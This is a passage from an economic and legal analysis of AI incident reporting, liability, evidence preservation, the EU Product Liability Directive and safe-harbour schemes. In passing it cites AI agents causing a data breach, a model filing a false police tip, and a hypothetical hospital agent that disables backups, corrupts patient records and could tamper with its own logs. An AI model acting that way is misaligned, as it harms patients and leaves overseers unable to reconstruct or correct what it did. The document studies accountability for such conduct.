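The calculation leaves out other reasons to report honestly. Concealment can lead to punitive damages or criminal charges, and some managers would report simply because the law requires it. Cruise lost far more from having its permits suspended than from its fines. Concealment is therefore probably less attractive than the calculation implies, but SB 53's penalty adds little to the incentive to report.

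### Rewarding companies that report themselves

One way to encourage reports is to reduce the penalty for companies that report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) found that people will report their own violations if the sanction for reporting is no higher than the sanction for not reporting multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

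For example, suppose the fine is $10 million and the authority catches one violator in five. Violators who stay silent pay $2 million on average, so they will come forward if the authority charges them that much or slightly less. Since violators still pay about the same on average, violations don't increase, and the authority saves the expense of investigating those who confess. The same reasoning applies if an act causes harm only some of the time and people report the harm.

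A confession saves more investigative work when an authority knows about the harm but not who caused it, because it ends the search. Hugging Face was in a similar position before OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large discount for an early confession and a smaller one once investigators have gathered substantial evidence.

But their scheme is designed to get reports without changing deterrence, and deterrence in the numerical example is already too weak. Suppose that q would stay at 0.2 if the developer kept silent. The developer would then expect to pay $200 million after a harm, so a law that capped its bill at $200 million if it reported would be enough to get the report. The precaution would still save it only $2 million, so it would still not take the precaution. To get both, the law would have to raise the amount a silent developer expects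 to pay, so that a developer that reported could still face a bill of at least $600 million.

It also matters whether the discount applies to a fine, which the state would collect, or to damages, which would go to the victims. If it applies to damages, the victims in this example would receive $200 million for a $1 billion loss. That is no less than they would receive on average if the developer had not reported, but much less than they would receive if it had reported without a discount.

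Kaplow and Shavell think that the discounts offered in practice are often too small to persuade people to come forward. They also note that some people do not know they have done anything reportable. For example, no discount could have led Anthropic to report the false police tip before finding it.

### When courts are hard to predict

Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes reasonable care does not have to pay. If everyone knew that courts required the $6 million precaution, taking it would remove the developer's entire expected liability, which is $20 million multiplied by q. The developer would therefore take it once q reached 0.3, instead of 0.6. A clear legal standard could thus make up for some of the claims that fail for lack of evidence.

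It could also make developers too cautious. With q at 0.7, meeting the standard would save the developer $14 million. If a court mistakenly required a $12 million precaution that prevented only $10 million of expected harm, no more than the $6 million one, the developer would still buy it.

Courts have not yet settled what reasonable care means for AI developers. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that negligence alone can work badly under this uncertainty, and that safety regulation can correct the problem. In an earlier version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explain that a company takes too little care when it has little idea where a court will set the standard, because a bit more care hardly improves its chance of winning. It may take too much when it has a fairly good idea of the standard, since a bit more care then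 improves its chance greatly.

When companies take too little care, Kolstad and colleagues would add a minimum safety standard set below the ideal level of care, because the fear of liability makes companies do more than the minimum. But the same standard would make matters worse if companies were already too cautious. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

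Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with a very uncertain standard of care. Frontier AI seems similar, so their argument supports combining liability with minimum safety standards. The argument supports reporting less directly. Reports could make the legal standard easier to predict by showing courts and developers which precautions work, but this might take years and many incidents.

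Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, worry more about courts that make mistakes. Unpredictable lawsuits can discourage companies from useful work, including innovation, so they think it may be worth assessing how risky companies are beforehand and setting safety standards accordingly. Incident reports could supply some of that information. But raising q calls for caution, because if a report helps people win claims for harm that the developer did not cause, the developer pays more and cannot reduce those payments by taking care.

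### A model of AI vendors and their customers

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, compare reporting and liability in a model of a vendor that sells an AI system to a business, such as the hospital. The vendor decides how much to spend on safety and how easy the system is for others to check. The customer then decides how closely to monitor it. A customer that cannot easily switch vendors monitors less, because it can do little about any problem it finds.

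In the model, regulators need evidence before they can punish the vendor, and the vendor controls much of that evidence. The vendor therefore makes its system only as easy to check as its customers' purchasing rules require. If the customer is locked in and nobody else can inspect the system, the vendor may also spend less on safety than is best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", because the vendor satisfies the visible requirements without doing enough to prevent harm.

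Reporting adds μρ to the vendor's expected penalty if harm occurs, where ρ is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on, and μ is the size of the consequences that follow. Liability linked directly to harm separately adds λ_O F_O. Increasing either amount makes the vendor spend more on safety, and equal increases have equal effects.

In the worked example, a vendor with a locked-in customer has a 37% chance of causing harm. Suppose μ is 0.5. If every reportable incident reached the regulator, the equations would give a zero chance of harm. If only a fifth did, the chance would fall to about 28%. If μ were zero, the chance would stay at 37% even with perfect reporting, because nothing would happen to the vendor after a report.

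These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for any real market. The model may also be too favourable to reporting, because it treats ρ as fixed, while real vendors can choose what to report. If μ rises but vendors still lose little by staying silent, Kaplow and Shavell's result implies that they will hide more incidents and ρ will fall.

The model may also be too favourable to liability, because it assumes that the vendor's control over evidence does not weaken this kind of liability. Burnat and Davidson describe it as a stylised benchmark and point out that even under the EU's no-fault product liability rules, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and causation. Without the agent's logs, a hospital would have much the same difficulty as a regulator.

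### What could take liability's place

Reputation is the most obvious substitute, but one report seems unlikely to cause a $600 million loss when the public sees only an anonymised annual summary. The survey on data breaches found that even customers who receive a notice rarely leave. Large business customers might react more strongly, since they have more to lose and more staff to assess the risk. But victims who were never customers cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

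A regulator could do more if it acted on what it learned from reports. In the last row of the table, official sanctions make the developer take care without any liability. The regulator might fine the developer in proportion to the harm, or suspend the model until the developer fixed it. But the incentive would come from the sanction, and the report would only help the regulator decide when to impose one.

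Reporting can also prevent harm by making precautions cheaper. Suppose nine other developers run the same 2% risk, and a report shows them how to halve it for $1 million each instead of $6 million. Even with q at 0.2, the precaution would save each of them $2 million, so they would all take it. Society would gain $81 million after the cost of the precautions. This is probably the best case for reporting as a partial substitute for liability, because it works without larger penalties. But someone has to find the cause and share it, and the state laws do little to ensure either. Developers would also still need some incentive to act. If they faced no liability and a possible $100 million loss of reputation, the precaution would save each of them only the $1 million it cost.

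Insurance alone could not replace the incentive that liability gives. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that companies have no reason to insure against harm they will not have to pay for. If liability exists, reporting could help insurers distinguish careful developers from careless ones, perhaps by their records of near misses. With q at 0.7, an insurer would expect to pay $14 million for a careless developer and $7 million for a careful one. If it could tell them apart, it could offer the careful developer a discount larger than the cost of the precaution. Insurance could also help pay for harms that exceed a developer's own assets, though insurers may struggle to price some of these risks.

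Weil and Arnold compare AI with climate change. Decades of good evidence about emissions did not give fossil fuel companies enough reason to cut them, whereas a carbon price would have made the companies bear the cost. Since nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it in advance, they see liability as the closest equivalent to a carbon price. They expect people will generally be able to attribute AI harms to particular systems. This may be optimistic, because the victim of the Hugging Face breach could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward. If such cases are common, liability will need reporting or notification to work properly.

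None of these substitutes compensates victims unless the law also gives them the money. A $700 million fine could make a developer as careful as $700 million in expected damages would, but the hospital and the patient would receive none of it. Liability does compensate victims, which is why Shavell describes it as an implicit insurer for them, but damages may not fully make up for death or serious injury. In such cases, *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence alone can be inefficient when potential victims can affect their exposure to the risk, and that adding safety regulation may be better.

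## How an incident report becomes evidence in a lawsuit

In the numerical example, reporting made the developer careful because it raised the chance of a successful claim from 20% to 70%. A report can raise that chance only if it, or the data behind it, reaches a court. Someone has to preserve the data, and the developer has to file the report. The victim then has to learn that the report exists, obtain it, persuade a judge to admit it and use it to prove part of her claim.

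### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a car crash shows how much can depend on data that the defendant controls. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

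Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, which said it did not have key data about the crash. They could not easily check this because Tesla's cars stored crash data in a format that only the company could read. Even federal investigators needed its help, as Fortune (2018) had reported a year before the accident. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the claimants hired a hacker to decode a chip they had recovered from the car, and he found the data within minutes. According to the account quoted by FlowingData (2025), the data was marked for deletion, and the chip showed that Tesla had received a copy moments after the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers.

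In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed two of the four claims but let a jury decide whether Autopilot had a defective design and whether Tesla had failed to warn about its dangers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains one theory, that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane road where the crash happened. Vehicle data can help with such a claim by showing whether the system was on, what it had detected and whether it warned the driver. The driver, McGee, said he had received no warning.

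The data also helped Tesla. According to CleanTechnica (2025), it showed that McGee had pressed the accelerator and overridden the 45 mph limit he had set. In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla, which had to pay $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but it is not final. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November Tesla was still urging a federal appeals court to overturn it, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court does not overturn the verdict, they want it to limit the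 punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million.

The jury also heard other evidence, including Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot, so nobody can tell how it would have decided without the recovered data. But without the chip, the claimants might never have seen that data.

### Keeping the logs

The patient in the hospital's case cannot get the evidence from a chip. The hospital's servers may show which fields changed and when, but the vendor and the developer probably hold the records of the agent's instructions, reasoning and attempted commands.

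In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Until then, it can usually delete data on its normal schedule. A developer that has reported an injury to the state would struggle to argue that it did not expect a lawsuit, so the report could help the patient by requiring the developer to keep the data, even if she never reads the report.

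The penalties for losing data depend on why the company lost it. If the company was careless and the data cannot be replaced, a federal judge can try to repair the harm to the patient's case, for example by letting her tell the jury about the loss. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the data would have hurt the company, or end the case in her favour, only if the company meant to deprive her of the data. State courts have their own rules. In another Florida case, a family has asked a state court to end the case in its favour, claiming that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over crash-test records (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

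Laws that require companies to keep logs may set too short a period. Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems apply, companies that supply or use these systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Suppose the hospital's agent counts as high-risk and injures the patient in January 2029. The vendor could delete the logs in July. If the patient discovered in October that the vendor's agent was to blame, EU product liability law would give her until October 2032 to sue, but the best evidence might already be gone.

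GovAI's proposal to specify what data developers must preserve could help here, and the voluntary federal practices of October 2026 suggest what to include. According to the National Law Review, companies should keep not only model weights and logs but also intermediate versions of the model, the test environment, and records of actions the agent attempted but the system rejected, as far as investigators need them. The logs should have timestamps, resist tampering, and allow investigators to reconstruct what the agent did. Companies should also check the evidence with models from a different family. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach could not fully meet that standard because they relied on a model that had taken part in it.

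Sidhu and colleagues propose keeping similar records for AI systems in general use, including the inputs, outputs, model version and settings, and any changes to the safeguards or to the tools the system can use. They acknowledge that more complete logs create a greater privacy risk. That risk would be serious at the hospital, where the agent's logs could contain thousands of people's medical details.

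One compromise would be to delete routine logs fairly quickly but keep those connected with an incident until the deadline for suing has passed. Somewhat similarly, American rules require a medical-device manufacturer to keep its file on a reportable event for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. But the compromise works only if someone notices the incident before the logs are routinely deleted. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false police tip, so under a 30-day deletion schedule the transcript would have been gone by then.

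### Finding the report and obtaining a copy

If the developer does file a report in California, the patient may never hear of it, because SB 53 keeps it from the public. But the developer presumably has a copy, which she could still demand through discovery, the exchange of evidence before an American trial. In federal court, she can generally obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The judge can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

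The state's copy could be harder to get. California law allows a public body to withhold information it received in confidence if a judge decides that the need for secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. The patient would normally have no reason to contest the withholding if the developer's copy was complete.

Her bigger problem is that discovery usually starts only after she has sued, and a federal judge can dismiss the lawsuit before then if her complaint does not contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. She may know only that her allergy record changed overnight. The report might identify the model involved, but she can't demand it from the developer until she knows which developer to sue. She could sue the hospital first and use that lawsuit to find out who supplied the agent, but a notice from the hospital or the vendor would be quicker and cheaper.

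The developer's internal investigation would probably be more useful to her than a four-item report, but also harder to get. The National Law Review advises companies to investigate under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can claim legal privilege. Similarly, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, wants in-house lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability.

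Legal privilege protects confidential legal advice, and a related rule gives some protection to documents that a company prepares because of a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. After hackers stole data from Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach, because Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of litigation. The same reasoning applies to a report that a law requires, so a reporting duty can create a document that the company cannot easily withhold.

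The company can still decide how candid to be in its incident report. California requires so little that a developer could file a few bland sentences and put its real analysis in a confidential memo to its lawyers. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice are less free to do this, because they must tell the authorities the chain of events and the root cause.

### Getting the report admitted

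Once the patient has the report, the developer might object that it is hearsay, a statement made outside court and used to prove that its contents are true. This objection would probably fail, because American courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it.

Parts of the report may still be inadmissible. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective, since this could discourage repairs. If the developer reported that it had stopped the agent from switching off backups, the patient could not use the change to show that the earlier version was defective. She might be able to use it for another purpose, such as rebutting a claim that the change was impossible. Many courts distinguish between the repair and the investigation that led to it, so she could have a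 better chance of getting the developer's account of what went wrong admitted.

Medical-device law shows how reports can be useful in court without counting as admissions of fault. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore learn about injuries they could not have seen themselves, while a frontier AI developer might not learn about such injuries.

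Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 803.16, a medical device report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the company caused the event, and the manufacturer may deny that it is one. This rule does not keep the report out of court, although a separate statute excludes most reports by hospitals from private lawsuits. A claimant can try to use a manufacturer's earlier reports to show that it knew about a problem. Courts are more cautious about treating them as proof that the device caused the claimant's own injury, because a manufacturer must often report before anyone has established the cause.

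The FDA also publishes many of these reports in a searchable database, with patients' names removed. A patient's lawyer can look up a device and find similar malfunctions before suing. The injured patient in the hospital's case probably could not have done this, because software for managing patient records generally does not count as a medical device in the United States.

### What the report could prove

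Even a detailed report may not prove that the agent caused the patient's injury. She has to show that the agent changed her allergy field and that this change led her doctor to prescribe the antibiotic. To do that, she needs the logs from that night and her medical chart. A report that the agent "altered several thousand records" would help, but the developer could argue that hers was not one of them.

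Reports about earlier incidents can do more to show that the harm was foreseeable. If the developer had already reported that the same agent switched off backups at another hospital, it would struggle to argue that the second case was unforeseeable. American courts usually require earlier incidents to be substantially similar to the one in the lawsuit, so the developer might point out that the other hospital used a different version or gave the agent different permissions.

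Hoefer points out that a candid report may also reveal when a company discovered a failure, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which could help a claimant or a prosecutor. Evidence of what the company knew is particularly important for punitive damages, which usually require something worse than ordinary carelessness. Understanding a warning and carrying on looks much worse than missing it, though missing it may still be negligent.

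The patient might also try to use a failure to report as evidence. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can establish negligence or count as evidence of it. California courts presume negligence if the breach caused an injury of the kind the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

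A late or missing report does not help the first victim's case much, because it cannot have caused an injury that had already happened. A patient injured later at a second hospital would have a better argument, but she would have to show that a timely report would have led someone to warn her hospital, and that the hospital would then have switched off the agent. This could be very hard to prove, because SB 53 does not require the state to pass on such warnings.

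Courts have disagreed about similar claims over medical devices. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a patient to pursue a claim that the manufacturer had failed to report problems to the FDA. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), partly because only federal law required the reports. A claim under a state AI law would avoid that objection, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the failure to report contributed to the injury.

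Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that even voluntary standards already carry some legal force, because American courts consider what was reasonable, not only what was common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though many tugs did without one. The National Law Review expects the federal practices to become a benchmark in the same way. If so, a developer that let an agent tamper with its own logs could struggle to defend that as reasonable, though the patient would still have to link the failure to her injury.

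### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has changed its product liability law to make several of these steps easier. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products, although a substantial update can bring old software under the new rules.

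The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Whether software counts as a product is one of the main uncertainties in American law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient could sue the vendor as the manufacturer of the agent. She could also sue the developer if its model was a defective component that made the agent defective. If both were liable, she could recover the full amount from either. Neither could use a contract to limit what it owed her, and a mistake by hospital staff would not reduce that amount.

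The hospital, however, could recover nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that was not used professionally. A freelancer whose files were destroyed by an AI agent could therefore claim for family photographs but not for client files. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim under the directive, though other laws may cover them.

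Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The European Union's explanatory notes to the directive add that the defendant may have to create new documents by compiling what it already has. A judge can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This could be useful with AI logs, since a company could otherwise comply by handing over millions of lines that the patient cannot analyse.

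The court can order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, though, and must consider the company's trade secrets. Article 9 applies once a claim is before a court, so whether the patient can get evidence earlier depends on national law. The article also covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a vendor that lawfully deleted its logs after six months may have nothing left to disclose.

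Article 10 then allows the patient to rely on rebuttable presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or reasonably foreseeable use

If the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury when such a defect typically causes that kind of injury. In complex cases, if proving a defect or causation would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. She would not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty.

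The protection these rules give depends on national law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws, and their progress has varied. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to seek compensation from the state.

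Countries that do adopt it on time cannot make the main rules stricter or weaker. But they may differ on how much proof a court requires, how it punishes a refusal to disclose evidence, and whether victims can recover money for pain and suffering. They may also differ on a defence that lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

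### How a serious-incident report could trigger a presumption

Suppose the vendor's agent injures a patient in an EU country, and the developer reports to the AI Office that the agent switched off a backup and overwrote several thousand records. The report does not by itself create a presumption that the agent was defective. Even a product recall does not create that presumption, although a court must consider the recall when deciding whether the product was defective.

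The report could still help the patient use each of the presumptions. It could make her claim plausible enough for the court to order the vendor and the developer to disclose their logs. If either company refused, the court would presume that its product was defective. But the patient would first need to see the report or learn enough about it elsewhere. Article 9 applies to defendants, so it does not entitle her to the AI Office's copy.

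A report might also show that the product broke a safety requirement. The European Union gives the example of a product that cannot record legally required information about its operation. If the developer reported that nobody could reconstruct the incident because a high-risk agent kept no logs, the patient could use the report to establish a presumption of defect. Filing the report late would probably not be enough, because the directive refers to product requirements, not the company's conduct after an accident.

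An account of the agent disabling the hospital's backup might persuade a court to find an obvious malfunction. The vendor could reply that the agent had permission to manage backup jobs and made a poor decision. The directive's own example of an obvious malfunction, a glass bottle that explodes, is much clearer.

A series of reports could be more useful than a single report for proving causation, because courts are supposed to decide what harm a defect typically causes mainly by looking at similar cases. If ten hospitals had reported that the same fault changed allergy fields, a patient injured later could more easily argue that her injury was typical of that fault. Even a report that ended with "cause unknown" could help her show that proof was excessively difficult, since she can hardly be expected to identify a cause that the developer could not find.

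Earlier reports could also weaken the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what one company knew. A published report from another developer would therefore count against the defence, but a confidential one might not, because a court could decide that the knowledge was not accessible.

### What a claimant would need in a report

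Current incident report forms are more useful to authorities than to claimants. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's form covers the product's identity and software version, the incident's start and end, when someone detected it, and its likely cause. Its questions about who was affected concentrate on users. The injured patient never used the agent, so a report could describe the effect on the hospital and leave her out. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a form that includes a wider range of people. It also covers how much autonomy the system had and whether it interacted with other systems.

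Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that would fill some of the gaps. Reporters would include information about people who were not users, and could mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. These labels would protect an honest company whose first estimate proved wrong, and show the patient which details to check. But the template is not designed for lawsuits, and it omits some of the information she would need most.

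| Information | How it would help the patient | Required by SB 53? | In Sidhu and colleagues' template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and every company that modified or ran it | Identifies whom to sue | No | Version, but not every company |
| When the incident began and when staff detected it | Connects it to her injury | Date of the incident only | Yes |
| The agent's instructions and permissions | Helps divide responsibility | No | Partly |
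| Harm to people who were not users | Shows that her injury is part of the incident | No | Yes |
| Suspected causes | Supports causation | No | Yes |
| Earlier warnings and who received them | Shows what the company knew | No | No |
| What logs exist, who holds them and when they will be deleted | Lets her ask for them in time | No | No |

A California developer could include any of this in its short description of the incident, but has little reason to volunteer it.

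The information about logs would probably be the most valuable addition, and one of the easiest to provide. The company would only have to identify the records and confirm that it had stopped their deletion, without admitting fault or publishing patients' details. Earlier warnings are more sensitive because they can be used as evidence that the company was reckless, and having to list them could make companies even more reluctant to document risks.

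Neither addition would help the patient if the form were kept only in a confidential government file. She would need at least a short notice with the incident's reference number, the companies involved and the date the logs would be deleted. Before filing a lawsuit, her lawyer could then ask those companies to preserve the logs, and could request the full report once the case began.

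## Protection from liability in return for reporting

A list of earlier warnings would help other companies prevent harm, but it would also help the injured patient's lawyer. If the vendor reported that its engineers had seen the agent switch off a backup at another hospital in March and had left the agent running, other vendors could check their own agents within days. The lawyer could use the same sentence against the vendor. A vendor that expects this will probably write a shorter report.

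Legislators have tried to resolve the conflict by protecting those who report. The mildest protection prevents a report from being used as evidence in court. Stronger protections waive the state's penalties, limit what a company owes its victims, or remove its liability altogether.

This order reflects how much each protection spares the company, which can differ from how much it harms the victim. If the state waives a fine, the victim loses nothing, because the money would not have gone to her. But if she cannot use the report in court, she may lose evidence she needs.

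| Protection | American example | Who pays the victim | Can the victim get the underlying facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report kept out of court | Air accident reports | The airline or manufacturer, if liable | Yes, mostly from public files |
| Report kept out of court | Hospitals' safety analyses | The hospital, if liable | Medical records, but not the analysis |
| Penalties waived | Pilots' confidential reports to NASA | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | Yes, but not from NASA's file on the reporter |
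| Liability limited | Childhood vaccines | A fund financed by a tax on vaccines | Medical records, but little from the manufacturer |
| Liability removed | Emergency vaccines and drugs | A government fund, in very few cases | Rarely, because few lawsuits can proceed |

### Keeping the report out of court

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes to prevent more of them. It cannot fine anyone or award damages. Under federal law, nobody may use any part of the Board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. This makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to cooperate and stops a jury from adopting the Board's opinion about the cause.

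The Board interprets this rule narrowly. It applies the ban only to the report in which its members adopt their conclusions, including the probable cause. The ban does not cover its investigators' factual reports, which the Board usually publishes along with interviews, measurements and flight data. Investigators can also testify under oath about what they found, but not about their opinion of what caused the crash.

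In 2009, for example, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. The families who sued could not have presented that conclusion to a jury, but their own experts could have reached the same one from the flight data.

Cockpit voice recordings get more protection, because pilots would otherwise work knowing that strangers might hear their last words. The Board publishes only a transcript of the relevant parts. If the transcript is not enough for a fair trial, a judge can let claimants obtain more and can restrict who hears the recording. Courts could give similar protection to an AI agent's transcripts that contain patients' details or trade secrets.

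Copying the rest of the rule for AI incident reports would be risky. In aviation, an independent board writes the report and puts the facts behind it on the public record, whereas under SB 53 the developer writes the report and nobody else has to collect the facts. If California kept that report out of court, the patient could lose the only official account of what happened.

In medicine, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports written by the organisation that may be at fault. A hospital can send an analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. The analysis then has an evidentiary privilege, so with narrow exceptions a claimant cannot obtain it or use it in court. Anyone who reveals it improperly may be fined.

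The privilege does not cover medical records, bills, other original records, or information that a hospital keeps separately for another purpose. If the hospital in the invented case analysed why its staff gave the agent permission to switch off backups, the patient could not obtain that analysis, but she could still demand her chart. She could probably obtain the agent's logs too, since the system created them during ordinary work and not for the patient safety organisation. The vendor would get no privilege for its own investigation, because the act protects health care providers.

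Hospitals have tried to extend the privilege to reports that state law requires. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family wanted a hospital's reports of harmful incidents, and the hospital argued that the privilege covered them because it had put them in its patient safety system. The Florida Supreme Court rejected the argument because Florida law required the hospital to create the reports and the state's constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful incidents.

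The same distinction could work for AI. A developer would have to disclose the facts the law requires, such as the model version, the time of the incident and whether logs exist. It could keep a candid discussion of the causes privileged if it shared the discussion with a body that passes lessons on to other developers. Companies would have a reason to classify as much as they could as privileged, so a law would have to list the facts that can never be privileged.

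The evidence that the medical privilege increases reporting is weak. In 2018, about 59% of American general hospitals told the health department's inspector general that they worked with a patient safety organisation. But hospitals missed half of the harmful events among patients treated that October, and a privilege does little to get staff to report events they have not recognised.

### Waiving penalties

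On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood what an instruction from air traffic control allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

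A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
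- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware or should have become aware of it

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who wrote one. This record does not show how many crashes the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved since 1976. NASA also warns that the number of reports does not measure how often a problem happens, because reporting is voluntary.

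The exclusion of accidents matters most for victims. The system mainly receives reports of events that hurt nobody, so usually no claimant needs the evidence. After a crash, the reporter loses the protection, the Board investigates, and the families can sue. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty covering international flights, the airline must pay proven damages of up to roughly $200,000 per passenger even if it was not at fault.

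An AI law could make a similar distinction. If a nurse noticed the wrong allergy field before anyone gave the patient the antibiotic, the vendor could report the near miss without risking a fine, and nobody would lose compensation. The protection would not apply if the patient received the antibiotic and was injured.

NASA's system protects individuals, whereas the reporting duties in the AI laws fall on companies. Under a separate FAA programme, an airline can avoid a fine if it discloses a violation before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for another eight days, on 1,451 flights. Inspectors later found cracks in six of the aircraft. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for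 $7.5 million in 2009.

An FAA supervisor knew that the aircraft were still flying and allowed it. A safe harbour, which protects a company only if it meets the stated conditions, is therefore of little use unless someone checks that the company has met them. In the case of AI, someone would have to confirm that the company had stopped the test or withdrawn the model.

### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, parents began suing manufacturers over injuries they attributed to the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Supreme Court later wrote that two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and that the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which combined limits on lawsuits, a duty to report injuries and a fund to compensate victims.

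A person injured by a vaccine must first file a claim against the federal government, not the manufacturer. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. A special master, a kind of judge who decides only these cases, awards money from a government fund. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease it prevents, finances the fund.

The act also made causation easier to prove. A table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which their symptoms must begin. For example, it covers Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, if symptoms begin 3 to 42 days after a flu vaccination. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove that something else did. Otherwise, the claimant must prove causation.

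The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, it pays $250,000. It also pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails, as long as the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. By 2025, it had compensated about 12,000 people and paid roughly $5 billion. In most of these cases, the government settled without accepting that the vaccine caused the harm.

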